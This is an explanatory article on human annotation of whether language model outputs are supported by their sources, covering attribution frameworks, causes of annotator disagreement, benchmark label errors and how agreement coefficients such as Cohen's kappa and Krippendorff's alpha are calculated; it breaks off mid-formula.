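# Human annotation of model outputs for entailment: agreement rates, split decisions and what small annotator panels can establish

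## Judging whether a claim follows from a source

In human annotation for entailment, people check what language models write against the texts it should be based on. An annotator reads a claim and a source, which together form a pair. The claim is a statement that a model wrote or extracted, and the source may be a news article, a clinical note or a web page that the model cited. If the claim follows from the source, the source is said to entail it, and the annotator labels the pair "supported". Researchers with hundreds of thousands of pairs can rarely pay people to read them all, so they ask a small panel of annotators to label a few hundred.

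The annotator instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) include an example in which a user asks when the subway opened in New York and the system answers that it first opened in late 1904. The source, a paragraph about the New York City Subway, gives the opening year as 1904 but no month. The annotator has to decide whether the source fully supports all of the information in the answer. It does not, because nothing in the paragraph indicates the part of the year. In a second version of the example, the answer is simply 1904, and the correct label is "supported".

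### Support and truth

The New York subway did open in late October 1904, so the claim is true, but the source doesn't support it. An annotator who knows the date has to set that knowledge aside. Conversely, if a pamphlet says "The earth is flat" and a model extracts the claim that the earth is flat, the pamphlet fully supports the claim even though it is false.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, used the flat-earth sentence to separate an author's trustworthiness from the author's stance towards the content, which together decide whether a statement is true. A reader can get only the stance from the text itself. Rashkin and colleagues made the same separation by telling annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that question to a different task. A collection of outputs can therefore score very well on support and still contain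 many errors that the models copied from their sources.

When a writer reports someone else's words, it takes some care to work out whether the writer endorses them. A writer who begins "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" endorses the claim, while "According to the press" only attributes it. Zaenen and colleagues found that an early entailment dataset missed this distinction. Its makers accepted that the kidnapping of a US citizen working in Riyadh followed from a news sentence in which a statement attributed to al Qaida "claimed" that the group had kidnapped an American there. If a model drops the word "claimed" when it summarizes such a sentence, the summary is unsupported, even if every name and place in it matches the source.

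### How strictly the claim must follow

Entailment is a strict relation in logic and linguistics. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes a definition on which one sentence entails another if the second is true in every model (roughly, every possible situation) in which the first is true. By this definition, "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", but "Bill didn't murder John" does not entail "Bill didn't kill John", because some killings are not murders.

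Annotators rarely work to that standard. They use a looser notion that goes back to the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions for language-processing systems that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, first defined a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically take the meaning of the hypothesis to follow from that of the text. For the second challenge, whose guidelines Poliak reprints, the organisers reworded the definition so that entailment holds if "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true", where t is the text and h the hypothesis. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still uses that definition years later.

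In one pair from the first PASCAL challenge, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he might have been wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994. The organisers considered that possibility but labelled the pair true, because the looser wording allowed very probable inferences. They relaxed only the required certainty. If a reader could not infer some part of the hypothesis from the text, the label was still false.

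They also allowed common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive or that a country's president is one of its citizens. Nobody has clearly defined what counts as common knowledge, and it is hard to see a principle that separates two pairs Zaenen and colleagues found in the first challenge's data. One, labelled true, required the reader to know that BSE, which the text glossed as mad cow disease, stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. The other, labelled false, required the reader to know that "Teen Spirit", in a text about the band Nirvana, is short for the song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

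Two judges working under the 2005 definition agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, even though the people who assembled the data had been told to avoid vague cases. A panel that labels a sample from a real collection can't leave such cases out, so it should expect a fair number of borderline pairs. Rashkin and colleagues were stricter than the RTE organisers. They told annotators to accept an output only if they could clearly infer all of it directly from the source, without further assumptions. Under that instruction, annotators could plausibly give the cardinal's pair the opposite label. Whoever runs a panel therefore has to choose a standard, write it down and report it with the results.

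### Attributable to Identified Sources

Much current practice follows Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework developed by Rashkin and colleagues. Under its core test, a statement is attributable to a source if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, accept the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the statement filled in.

Model outputs complicate the test because their meaning often depends on the preceding conversation. An annotator cannot judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Given the preceding questions, it means that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Linguists call such a spelled-out paraphrase an explicature, and the annotator compares this paraphrase with the source.

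In practice, annotators answer two questions in order. First they see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can interpret all of the information in the output. They see the source only if they answer yes, and then decide whether it fully supports everything in the output. Hiding the source at first turned out to matter a lot, because annotators who can see it tend to forgive an unclear pronoun when the source helps them guess what the pronoun refers to. Annotators can also flag output-source pairs that are too damaged to judge or that require expert knowledge.

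The reported share of supported outputs covers only those that passed the filter because annotators could interpret them. For a small version of Google's T5 language model without task-specific training, annotators could interpret 43% of the answers and found 82.6% of those supported. After training on the task, the figures were 99% and 87.9%. The support figures alone make the two systems look nearly equal because they leave out the 57% of answers from the model without task-specific training that annotators could not interpret.

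Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad labelled the items. Five judged each item, and the majority vote decided its label. The annotators had no background in linguistics but trained for this task, starting with a pilot of 50 to 100 items in which they had to justify every rating in writing. The study covered four datasets, and the table gives the results for the support question. Percent agreement is the share of comparisons between two annotators in which both gave the same label. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing.

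| Outputs judged | Percent agreement | Alpha | Judgements that passed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 89% | 0.69 | 98% |
| Conversational answers (QReCC) | 89% | 0.76 | 99%, both conversational datasets together |
| Conversational answers (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 88% | 0.79 | 99%, both conversational datasets together |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 92% | 0.74 | 96% |

The scores in the audit column deserve less weight than they appear to. A project lead from the annotators' own team did the audit, checking 4% of the judgements on conversations, 7% of those on summaries and 26% of those on tables. The score fell as the share checked rose, and Rashkin and colleagues regard the 96% as the most representative.

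As a harder test, two of the paper's co-authors labelled 50 examples from each of two datasets, first separately and then by discussion until they reached a consensus. Annotators matched that consensus on whether the source supported the output in 86% of comparisons for news summaries and 78% for QReCC answers. On whether a news summary was interpretable, they matched it in 60%, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the co-authors, and I suspect shared training accounts for part of the gap.

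Later researchers have studied attribution in other languages. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) had annotators judge answers both in the language of the query and after machine translation into English. It reports how often labels match the majority vote, which differs from percent agreement between annotators.

### Labels and units

AIS uses two labels and counts anything short of full support as unsupported, which can be harsh on partly correct answers. In one of the training examples, a system is asked who has won the most All-Star MVP awards and lists six basketball players with four each. According to the source, Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant won four each, but the other four players won three each. The whole answer is labelled "not fully attributable", as it would be if all six names were wrong.

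*WiCE* (2023), a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia and the web articles they cite, has a middle label, "partially supported". This keeps some information that would be lost with only two labels, but anyone who later needs a single figure has to decide whether partial support counts as a pass, a failure or something in between.

A different three-way scheme instead divides the hypotheses that don't follow from the text. In the 2008 round of the RTE competition, described in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, annotators separated hypotheses that the text contradicts from those whose truth it leaves unknown. A text about falling food prices contradicts the hypothesis that food prices are on the increase. A text about a tornado that killed four people at a boy scout camp leaves it unknown whether four boy scouts died, because the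 dead may have included adults. In an audit of a model, this distinction separates outputs that reverse the source from outputs that add to it. The organisers could merge the two labels into "no entailment" for a two-label score, but splitting a single "no entailment" label would have meant asking the annotators again. The extra distinction also gave annotators one more thing to disagree about, and Giampiccolo and colleagues report disputes over whether a text contradicted a hypothesis or left it unknown.

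Researchers must also choose the unit of text that annotators judge. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole outputs, partly because one unsupported phrase was enough to fail the whole output, and partly because sentences that each follow from a source can mislead in combination, for instance when a summary puts events in the wrong order. Annotators can instead judge each sentence separately. *WiCE* uses software to split each sentence into smaller subclaims, has people label only those, and applies fixed rules to combine their labels into one for the sentence. The choice of unit affects both what annotators catch and the reported failure rate. If one of an answer's ten claims is unsupported, that is one failure out of one when counting answers, but one out of ten when counting claims.

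### What the panel is for

A panel's labels can themselves be the result of a study, as when Rashkin and colleagues had annotators check 200 reference texts from each of four existing datasets. Reference texts are the examples of good output that developers use to train and score systems, so their sources should support them. Among the interpretable texts, annotators found support for 91% in ToTTo, 87.8% in QReCC, 54.1% in CNN/DM and 15.6% in Wizard of Wikipedia. The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies had been free to add their own opinions and experiences, which helps explain the low figure. The CNN/DM news summaries came from journalists' highlights, which often assumed things the article left out. In one summary, Blackpool is at the bottom of its football league, a fact that appears nowhere in the article.

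The other job is to check an automatic judge, a model that labels pairs in place of people. The judge labels the whole collection, the panel labels a few hundred of the same pairs, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels to learn how far they can trust the judge on the rest. The idea is older than today's language models. Poliak describes a 2019 attempt to catch errors in summaries with entailment models, which were not accurate enough to rank the summaries, and a 2020 study in which newer models did significantly better. A wrong label from the panel distorts the estimate of the dataset's quality when the panel measures the dataset directly, but when the panel is checking a judge, it can make a correct judgment look wrong or hide a real error.

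### Who sits on panels

The annotators in Hyderabad could flag and skip a technical pair, such as one about the enzymes of the Krebs cycle. A team auditing claims drawn from clinical notes cannot skip everything technical, so it needs people who can understand the sources, and their time is expensive. Reading is slow even for practised generalists, who by the end of the AIS study took an average of 73 seconds on a conversational item and 264 seconds on a news summary.

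*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review by Yang, Ko and Woo published in August 2026, provides the best recent count of who rates model outputs. It covers 71 studies in which people rated model responses. In 51 of them, the panel consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Panels had one or two people in 22 studies, three to five in 25, and six or more in 21, with three studies unclear. Most panels rated qualities such as accuracy and clarity, often on five-point scales, so the review is direct evidence about the makeup and size of panels but only indirect evidence about entailment judgments. Small expert panels usually have about two to seven people. The number of labels each pair received matters as well as the number of annotators, and the two can differ. The AIS study, for example, had nine annotators and five votes per item.

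### The example table

The votes below are made up. In this example, a research team draws 300 pairs from a collection of 500,000, where each pair has a single claim. Three annotators each label all 300 as supported or unsupported.

| Majority label | Vote | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3–0 | 240 |
| Supported | 2–1 | 27 |
| Unsupported | 2–1 | 15 |
| Unsupported | 3–0 | 18 |

The pairs in the two middle rows are split decisions, on which the panel was not unanimous.

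## Why careful annotators disagree about support

In the example table, the panel split two to one on 42 of the 300 pairs, but the votes alone aren't enough to tell why. Someone may have made a label error, a label that is wrong under the instructions, perhaps by misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. The pair may also be ambiguous, meaning that the instructions and the text allow more than one defensible label, so careful annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake.

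Errors are easiest to see when annotators explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. In one pair, the source text was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the claim was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator judged that the claim followed and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". The other three judged that it did not follow. When all four reread the reasons at least a month later, they all rejected this one, including the annotator who wrote it.

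*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair that is harder to settle. The source describes a "converted trawler" whose crew radioed the coastguard, and the claim calls the vessel a fishing boat. A trawler is a fishing boat, but the owner of a converted one may no longer fish with it. An annotator can defend either label, and rereading the source doesn't help. If one annotator in four accepts the claim, though, the vote is 3–1 against, the same as for the newspaper.

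The same problem arises for a whole sample. Suppose that all 300 pairs in the example table are clear, and that each annotator gets 5% of them wrong, independently of the others. The panel then splits on about 14% of the pairs, or 43. Suppose instead that nobody makes any errors, but 56 pairs are ambiguous and each annotator is equally likely to choose either label for them. Three people choosing at random split three times out of four, which gives 42 split decisions. The other 14 ambiguous pairs get unanimous votes, so nobody notices that they are ambiguous. The direction of the votes helps only a little in distinguishing errors from ambiguity. Because most pairs are supported, errors would leave far more splits with a supported majority than with an unsupported one, while evenly ambiguous pairs would leave about equal numbers. The table has 27 splits with a supported majority and 15 with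 an unsupported one, which would fit a mixture of errors and ambiguity.

### Hard cases

Missing background knowledge is a common source of ambiguity. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a news article and a claim that use different names for a football club, "Red Devils" and "United". An annotator who follows English football knows that both can mean Manchester United and labels the claim supported. Someone who doesn't follow it sees no link between the names and labels the claim unsupported. An instruction to allow common knowledge wouldn't help, because the two annotators disagree about what is common knowledge. In a more technical example, a document lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among the sounds of the Araona language, and the claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ. The two are the same sound, and a linguist might supply that fact without noticing.

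In other pairs, the reference is unclear. One document describes a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson. Almost any reader would assume they are the same man, but the source gives only his surname. The grammar can also be ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues discuss a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports the summary if Brexit is read as a separate event that also preceded Merkel's speech, but not if the phrase means that Trump commented on both subjects.

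Vague words leave annotators to decide where a category ends. An Irish betting company deleted an offensive tweet, and its spokesperson said that it was a joke and that no offence was meant. Annotators judging the claim that the company apologised must decide whether such a statement is an apology, and people differ on that. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) includes a sharper disagreement. A speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough and says that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Of five annotators who judged the claim that the place doesn't hold many people, three said that it followed from the source and two said that the source contradicted it.

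Annotators can disagree about rounded numbers. If the source gives 1000.3 and the claim says 1000, one annotator may accept the rounding and another may insist on the exact figure. The sensible choice depends on what the number is for. Most readers would accept 1,000 for a crowd of 1,001, but they might be less willing to accept a rounded laboratory value in a clinical note.

### Errors and ambiguity in 14 benchmarks

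Seo and colleagues measured how often such problems occur in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare automatic judges. They drew on 14 public datasets of claims and documents, covering news, meetings, medicine, law and other subjects. A language model first removed claims too unclear on their own to check, such as one that begins with an unexplained "this". This removed about 42% of the examples, and a further 3% were removed because they copied the document almost word for word. Balancing the two labels left 1,749 examples.

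They then used models to choose which examples people should inspect. Four large language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one contradicted the original human label on 40% of the examples. Another model, prompted in three different ways, checked whether the explanations were complete, coherent and faithful to the document. The researchers kept only the 344 examples that passed all three checks.

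Five of the paper's authors inspected those examples by hand, with two people and about four minutes for each. Each annotator judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted the example as a model error. They rechecked conflicting answers for slips, then classed everything else as ambiguous. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors.

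| Main cause of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context: incomplete information or indirect reference | 37.7% | "Richardson" and "Terry Richardson" |
| Language: several meanings, or vague wording | 29.6% | Whether "no offence was meant" is an apology |
| Knowledge that the document doesn't supply | 20.1% | "Red Devils" and "United" |
| Numbers: precision and rounding | 10.1% | 1000.3 and 1000 |
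| Other | 2.5% | |

Together, the wrong and ambiguous labels make up about 16% of the 1,749 examples, and the true share is probably higher. Nobody inspected the other 1,405 by hand. An error could survive among them if all four models made the same mistake as the original annotators, or if the model that noticed it gave a poor explanation. The first filter had also discarded many unclear claims before the count. TofuEval MeetingBank, a set of model-written meeting summaries and one of the 14 datasets, allows a rough comparison. Seo and colleagues found 11 ambiguous examples among 100 from this dataset. Koupaee and colleagues had linguists read 770 of its summary sentences without such a filter, and the linguists identified 131 as ambiguous, or 17%. Seo and colleagues also warn that the 16% isn't an error rate for the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

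Some of the 117 may not be label errors. The researchers applied the same instructions to all 14 datasets, counting a claim as supported if the document states or implies all the claim's information. An original annotator who rejected an implied claim may have been correctly following stricter instructions. In the examples from one news-summary dataset, AggreFact-CNN, the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62 during the cleaning, while the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. Either careless original labelling or a more lenient standard during the cleaning could explain this shift.

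In the first round of inspection, the two annotators' answers matched on only 52.4% of the examples. This figure isn't comparable to the roughly 90% agreement in the AIS study, because Seo and colleagues' annotators saw only examples on which a capable model had contradicted the original label and produced plausible reasoning for doing so. They were also judging that reasoning and looking for debatable points, which is harder than choosing one of two labels. A panel that labels a random sample of pairs should expect to agree far more often.

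The cleaning changed which judges looked best. The table shows the five top-ranked models from the comparison, all current in early 2025. The score is macro F1, which averages performance on the two labels and is 100 for a perfect judge.

| Judge | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
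| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth after the data was cleaned. Anyone choosing a judge from the uncleaned data would have preferred it to o1, which scored four points higher than MiniCheck on the cleaned data.

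The scores on the ambiguous examples need careful interpretation, because random guessing would score much higher than 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, but their selection method probably matters more. An example could enter the ambiguous set only if a large language model had disagreed with its original label, so similar models were bound to score badly there. The same selection may explain part of MiniCheck's fall, because the researchers corrected labels only where a large general-purpose model had disagreed with them. They excluded the four models that did the filtering from the ranking, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A comparison that ignores the original labels is more convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clean examples and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

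### What more annotators change

If annotators disagreed only because of slips, researchers could settle the disagreement by asking more people and taking the majority answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five entailment datasets. They asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

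Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reasoned that careless ratings of a pair with one right answer should scatter around a single point. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters, and new raters should fall into the same two. To test this, they held back 10 ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the held-back ratings. The models did equally well on most pairs. Where they differed, the model with several curves nearly always predicted better, so the extra clusters were not accidents of the first sample. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also report that disagreement persisted when they varied how much context the raters saw.

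Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went further and collected 100 labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from two large entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Annotators labeled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). The researchers screened annotators with easy questions, then hid pairs with an established correct label among the rest. Anyone whose accuracy on those pairs fell below 75% had to stop. These checks make it hard to attribute the remaining disagreement to carelessness.

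For some pairs, the extra votes produced a clear majority. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said this followed, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it didn't. For other pairs, the votes stayed divided. In one, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person "is falling to safety". Of the 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

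The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Those rates apply only to hard pairs, since Nie and colleagues deliberately picked ones on which the original five annotators had voted 3–2 or 3–1–1. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 pairs each. Selecting pairs with close votes also selects some whose original majority was a fluke. If 93% of people think a claim doesn't follow, a panel of five will reach the opposite majority only about three times in a thousand, but some such majorities are likely in a dataset of 10,000 pairs.

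To check whether the divided votes were stable, the researchers collected 100 new labels per pair from different people for 200 pairs in each set. The two groups' votes were distributed very similarly. Their majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, so even 100 votes didn't reliably determine the majority label on the hardest pairs. A panel of three can't reliably identify the majority label on such pairs either.

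Both studies deliberately gave annotators light instructions to see how people naturally draw inferences, so neither shows how much disagreement would survive a detailed rulebook. Some of the disagreement in ChaosNLI also disappears when a panel judges only whether a claim is supported or unsupported. If one annotator says that a source contradicts a claim and another says that it leaves the claim open, both would label the claim unsupported.

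### The reasons behind the labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed their study to separate errors from genuine variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and could give more than one label if they wrote a reason for each. This produced 1,933 combinations of label and reason. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all of these, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotators who had given it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it.

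By that test, 129 (about 15%) of the 878 different labels that the pairs had received were errors. Removing them raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. A rise was to be expected, since many of the removed labels had each been chosen by only one person. Variation remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair. When the researchers instead kept only the labels whose reasons a majority of the other annotators accepted, alpha reached 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28.

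The test isn't perfect, because people can change their minds about a defensible label after reading what others wrote. In the newspaper pair, a second annotator decided that the source contradicted the $5 claim because it "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". This annotator later rejected that reason, while two colleagues accepted it. Whether the label counts as an error therefore depends on whether its author or the colleagues judge it.

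The study also shows that the votes reveal little without the annotators' reasons. The researchers ranked the labels from fewest to most votes among the four annotators, and only 42 of the first 100 were errors. An auditor who assumed that a label with few votes was wrong would have been mistaken more often than not on these pairs, though they are harder than an ordinary sample. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds of labels to separate the difficulty of each pair from stable differences between annotators, such as how strict or lenient they are.

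Jiang and de Marneffe used the texts of ChaosNLI pairs with 100 votes each to work out why people might disagree. They listed ten reasons and grouped them into three classes. Pairs with several reasons count more than once in the table.

| Class | Reasons, with the number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Likely but unstated inference (165), word meaning (124), implied meaning (24), typos and fragments (22), presupposition (12) |
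| Gaps in the guidelines | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing (75), claims phrased as questions (15), which time the claim refers to (12) |
| Annotator behaviour | Accepting small additions (51), being swayed by shared wording (8) |

The largest group of disagreements involves inferences that are likely but not certain. In one example, Sir James nods after someone calls a thing absurd, and the claim is that he thinks it's absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 said that this followed and 35 said that the source left it open. The annotators' habits are more worrying for an audit. One source states that 58 percent of a company's hospital beds lie empty, and the claim repeats this but adds "said the report". The source mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators accepted the claim. If a panel were checking whether a model invents details, nearly all its members would agree on the wrong answer.

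Giving annotators richer evidence may not make them agree more. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 225 SNLI pairs whose sources were photo captions. Five annotators judged each claim against the caption and later against the photo itself. The photo reduced disagreement on 63 pairs and increased it on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The photo answered some questions that the caption had left open, but it also gave annotators new details to interpret differently. Since a photo is a different kind of evidence from a longer text, and all the pairs were originally labelled neutral, the result is only weak evidence of what would happen if a panel received more of an article.

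Annotators in the study also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They still averaged 4.67 on captions that split them 3–2, compared with 5.39 when they were unanimous, so asking annotators how sure they are will miss many ambiguous pairs. In 157 of 850 comparisons of an annotator's two explanations for the same claim, the annotator kept the label but changed the reason for it.

### Keeping disagreement or tightening the instructions

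Researchers who want to preserve disagreement often call it human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in 2022. These researchers argue that a single label loses information about how people understand a text. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that ambiguity in the language deserves special attention because it doesn't depend on the annotators or their guidelines. They concede that clearer instructions can fix gaps in the guidelines, and that some disagreement is more likely error, such as when an annotator is swayed by shared wording.

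The dispute over how strictly to define entailment is about as old as the task. Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that the task needed a more precise definition, including limits on the use of world knowledge. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to untrained people and that systems should learn the inferences people actually make. Later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach, which helps explain why annotators disagree so much on SNLI and MNLI.

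Tighter instructions are easier to justify for a panel that checks support than for research on how people reason. A team auditing a model doesn't need to know what readers would naturally conclude from Sir James's nod. It can decide that likely inferences don't count, which makes the claim unsupported. This also weakens Jayaweera and Dorr's distinction, because Jiang and de Marneffe's most common reason for disagreement falls under uncertain sentence meaning but in practice depends heavily on how much certainty the instructions demand. Rules on rounding, surnames and outside knowledge would settle many of the other cases.

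Some evidence suggests that instructions matter, although it comes from models rather than human annotators. Seo and colleagues ran the same judges on their 159 ambiguous examples with two different prompts. One allowed the model to accept claims that the document "strongly implied". The other instructed it to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document, and included nine worked examples. With the stricter prompt, the share of claims labelled supported fell from about 86% to 60% for o1 and from 56% to 39% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two models shrank from about 30 points, but they still differed by about 21.

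Annotators also disagree when they have good instructions. The AIS annotators had detailed guidelines and training, but they still gave different labels in about one comparison in ten. Jayaweera and Dorr cite a re-annotation of data from the first RTE challenge in which judges reached only 91% agreement, even after the researchers had removed the problematic examples. None of these studies gave the same people the same pairs under loose and then strict instructions, which would be the most direct test.

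The expert labels on TofuEval MeetingBank provide some evidence for both sides. Koupaee and colleagues called a summary sentence ambiguous only if its different readings led to different verdicts on whether the source supported it. Professional linguists marked such sentences and sorted them into 16 types, and two further experts made the final decisions. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous had a kappa of about 0.73 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). So trained people can recognise ambiguity fairly consistently, which would be surprising if it were just noise. Leaving out the ambiguous sentences improved automatic judges' agreement with the human labels in every set-up the researchers tried.

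But 29% of the ambiguities involved implicit reasoning, and a rule could decide many of those. In one of the paper's examples, a source says that parents rescued their boy from a pit, and the summary says that they "jumped in". That detail is unsupported under the AIS instruction to accept only what follows without further assumptions. A rule is much less help with the converted trawler, or with whether 40,000 people is many. A team could still write one, but the annotators would then be agreeing on the team's convention, and another team could reasonably choose the opposite.

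A panel can therefore run a pilot round to find the disagreements that a rule would settle, and write those rules before the main sample. For the remaining disagreements, it helps to have annotators write a short reason for their label and mark any pair for which they could defend the other one. In the example table, these notes would show which of the 42 split decisions came from a misreading and which from a claim like the one about the trawler.

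## Agreement rates and how they are calculated

Researchers usually summarize a panel's votes with one or two agreement figures, and the choice of figure greatly affects how high agreement appears. Correct calculations on the votes in the example table give 95%, 91% or 86% agreement, or a coefficient of 0.57 or 0.88.

### Percent agreement and unanimity

With three annotators, each pair has three comparisons, one for every two annotators. All three match if the vote is unanimous, and only one matches if it is 2–1. In the example table, the 258 unanimous pairs give 774 matches and the 42 split decisions give 42. That makes 816 matches in 900 comparisons, or 90.7% agreement.

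The unanimity rate is the share of pairs on which every annotator gave the same label, here 258 out of 300, or 86%. It is easy to understand, but it falls as the panel grows, so readers can't compare rates from panels of different sizes. If each annotator independently gets 5% of clear pairs wrong, percent agreement is 90.5% for a panel of any size, while the unanimity rate is about 86% for three annotators, 77% for five and 70% for seven.

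Some researchers instead report how often an annotator's label matches the majority label. In the example table, 858 of 900 votes match, or 95.3%. This measure makes agreement look higher than the other two do, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

None of the three percentages accounts for how common each label is. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the example of two raters who each give the positive rating 90% of the time, independently of each other. Both choose it for 81% of cases and both reject it for 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two annotators who each label 90% of claims as supported could reach the same figure without reading the sources. Since each labels only 10% of claims as unsupported, they must agree on at least 80% of claims, even if they never label the same claim as unsupported.

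### Four ways to correct for guessing

Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by subtracting the agreement that guessing would produce. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected from guessing, they all have the form

(A − C) / (1 − C)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. A negative result means the annotators agreed less often than the guessing model predicts. The coefficients differ in how they calculate C, the agreement expected from guessing, because they are based on different models of guessing.

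**Cohen's kappa**, from 1960, is for two annotators. It assumes that both guess on every pair, independently, but that each keeps their own rate of saying "supported". If those rates are p₁ and p₂, then

C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa has to be calculated for two annotators at a time, which the example table doesn't allow because it doesn't record who cast the dissenting votes. If the three annotators dissented equally often, each of them labeled 263 pairs as supported, and any two of them have a kappa of 0.57. But one annotator could have cast all 42 dissenting votes. The other two would then have a kappa of 1 with each other and only 0.38 with the dissenter. Percent agreement for the whole panel is 90.7% in both cases.

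**Fleiss' kappa**, from 1971, takes any number of annotators. It also assumes that everyone guesses on every pair, but with a single shared rate p, which is the share of all labels that are "supported":

C = p² + (1 − p)²

With two annotators, Fleiss' kappa is the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* discusses alongside Cohen's kappa. The annotators in the example table gave 900 labels, of which 789 (87.7%) were "supported". Annotators guessing at that rate would agree in 78.4% of comparisons. The observed agreement was 90.7%, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.907 − 0.784) / (1 − 0.784), or 0.57.

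**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 900, without replacement, differ. This is 2 × 789 × 111 / (900 × 899), or 21.6%. The observed disagreement is 9.3%, so alpha is also 0.57.

Krippendorff's alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa here only because it calculates chance agreement by drawing labels without replacement, which changes the third decimal place. Even with two annotators and 50 pairs, this would add only about 0.004. Alpha is useful because it works when some annotators skipped some pairs. On an ordered scale, it can also count "supported" against "partially supported" as a smaller disagreement than "supported" against "unsupported".

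**Gwet's AC1**, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s, has a different idea of guessing. It assumes that annotators know the answer for most pairs and toss a fair coin for the rest. When at least one of two annotators tosses a coin, they agree half the time, so C is half the share of comparisons that involve a coin toss. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels are evenly divided and 0 when all of them are the same. For two labels this gives

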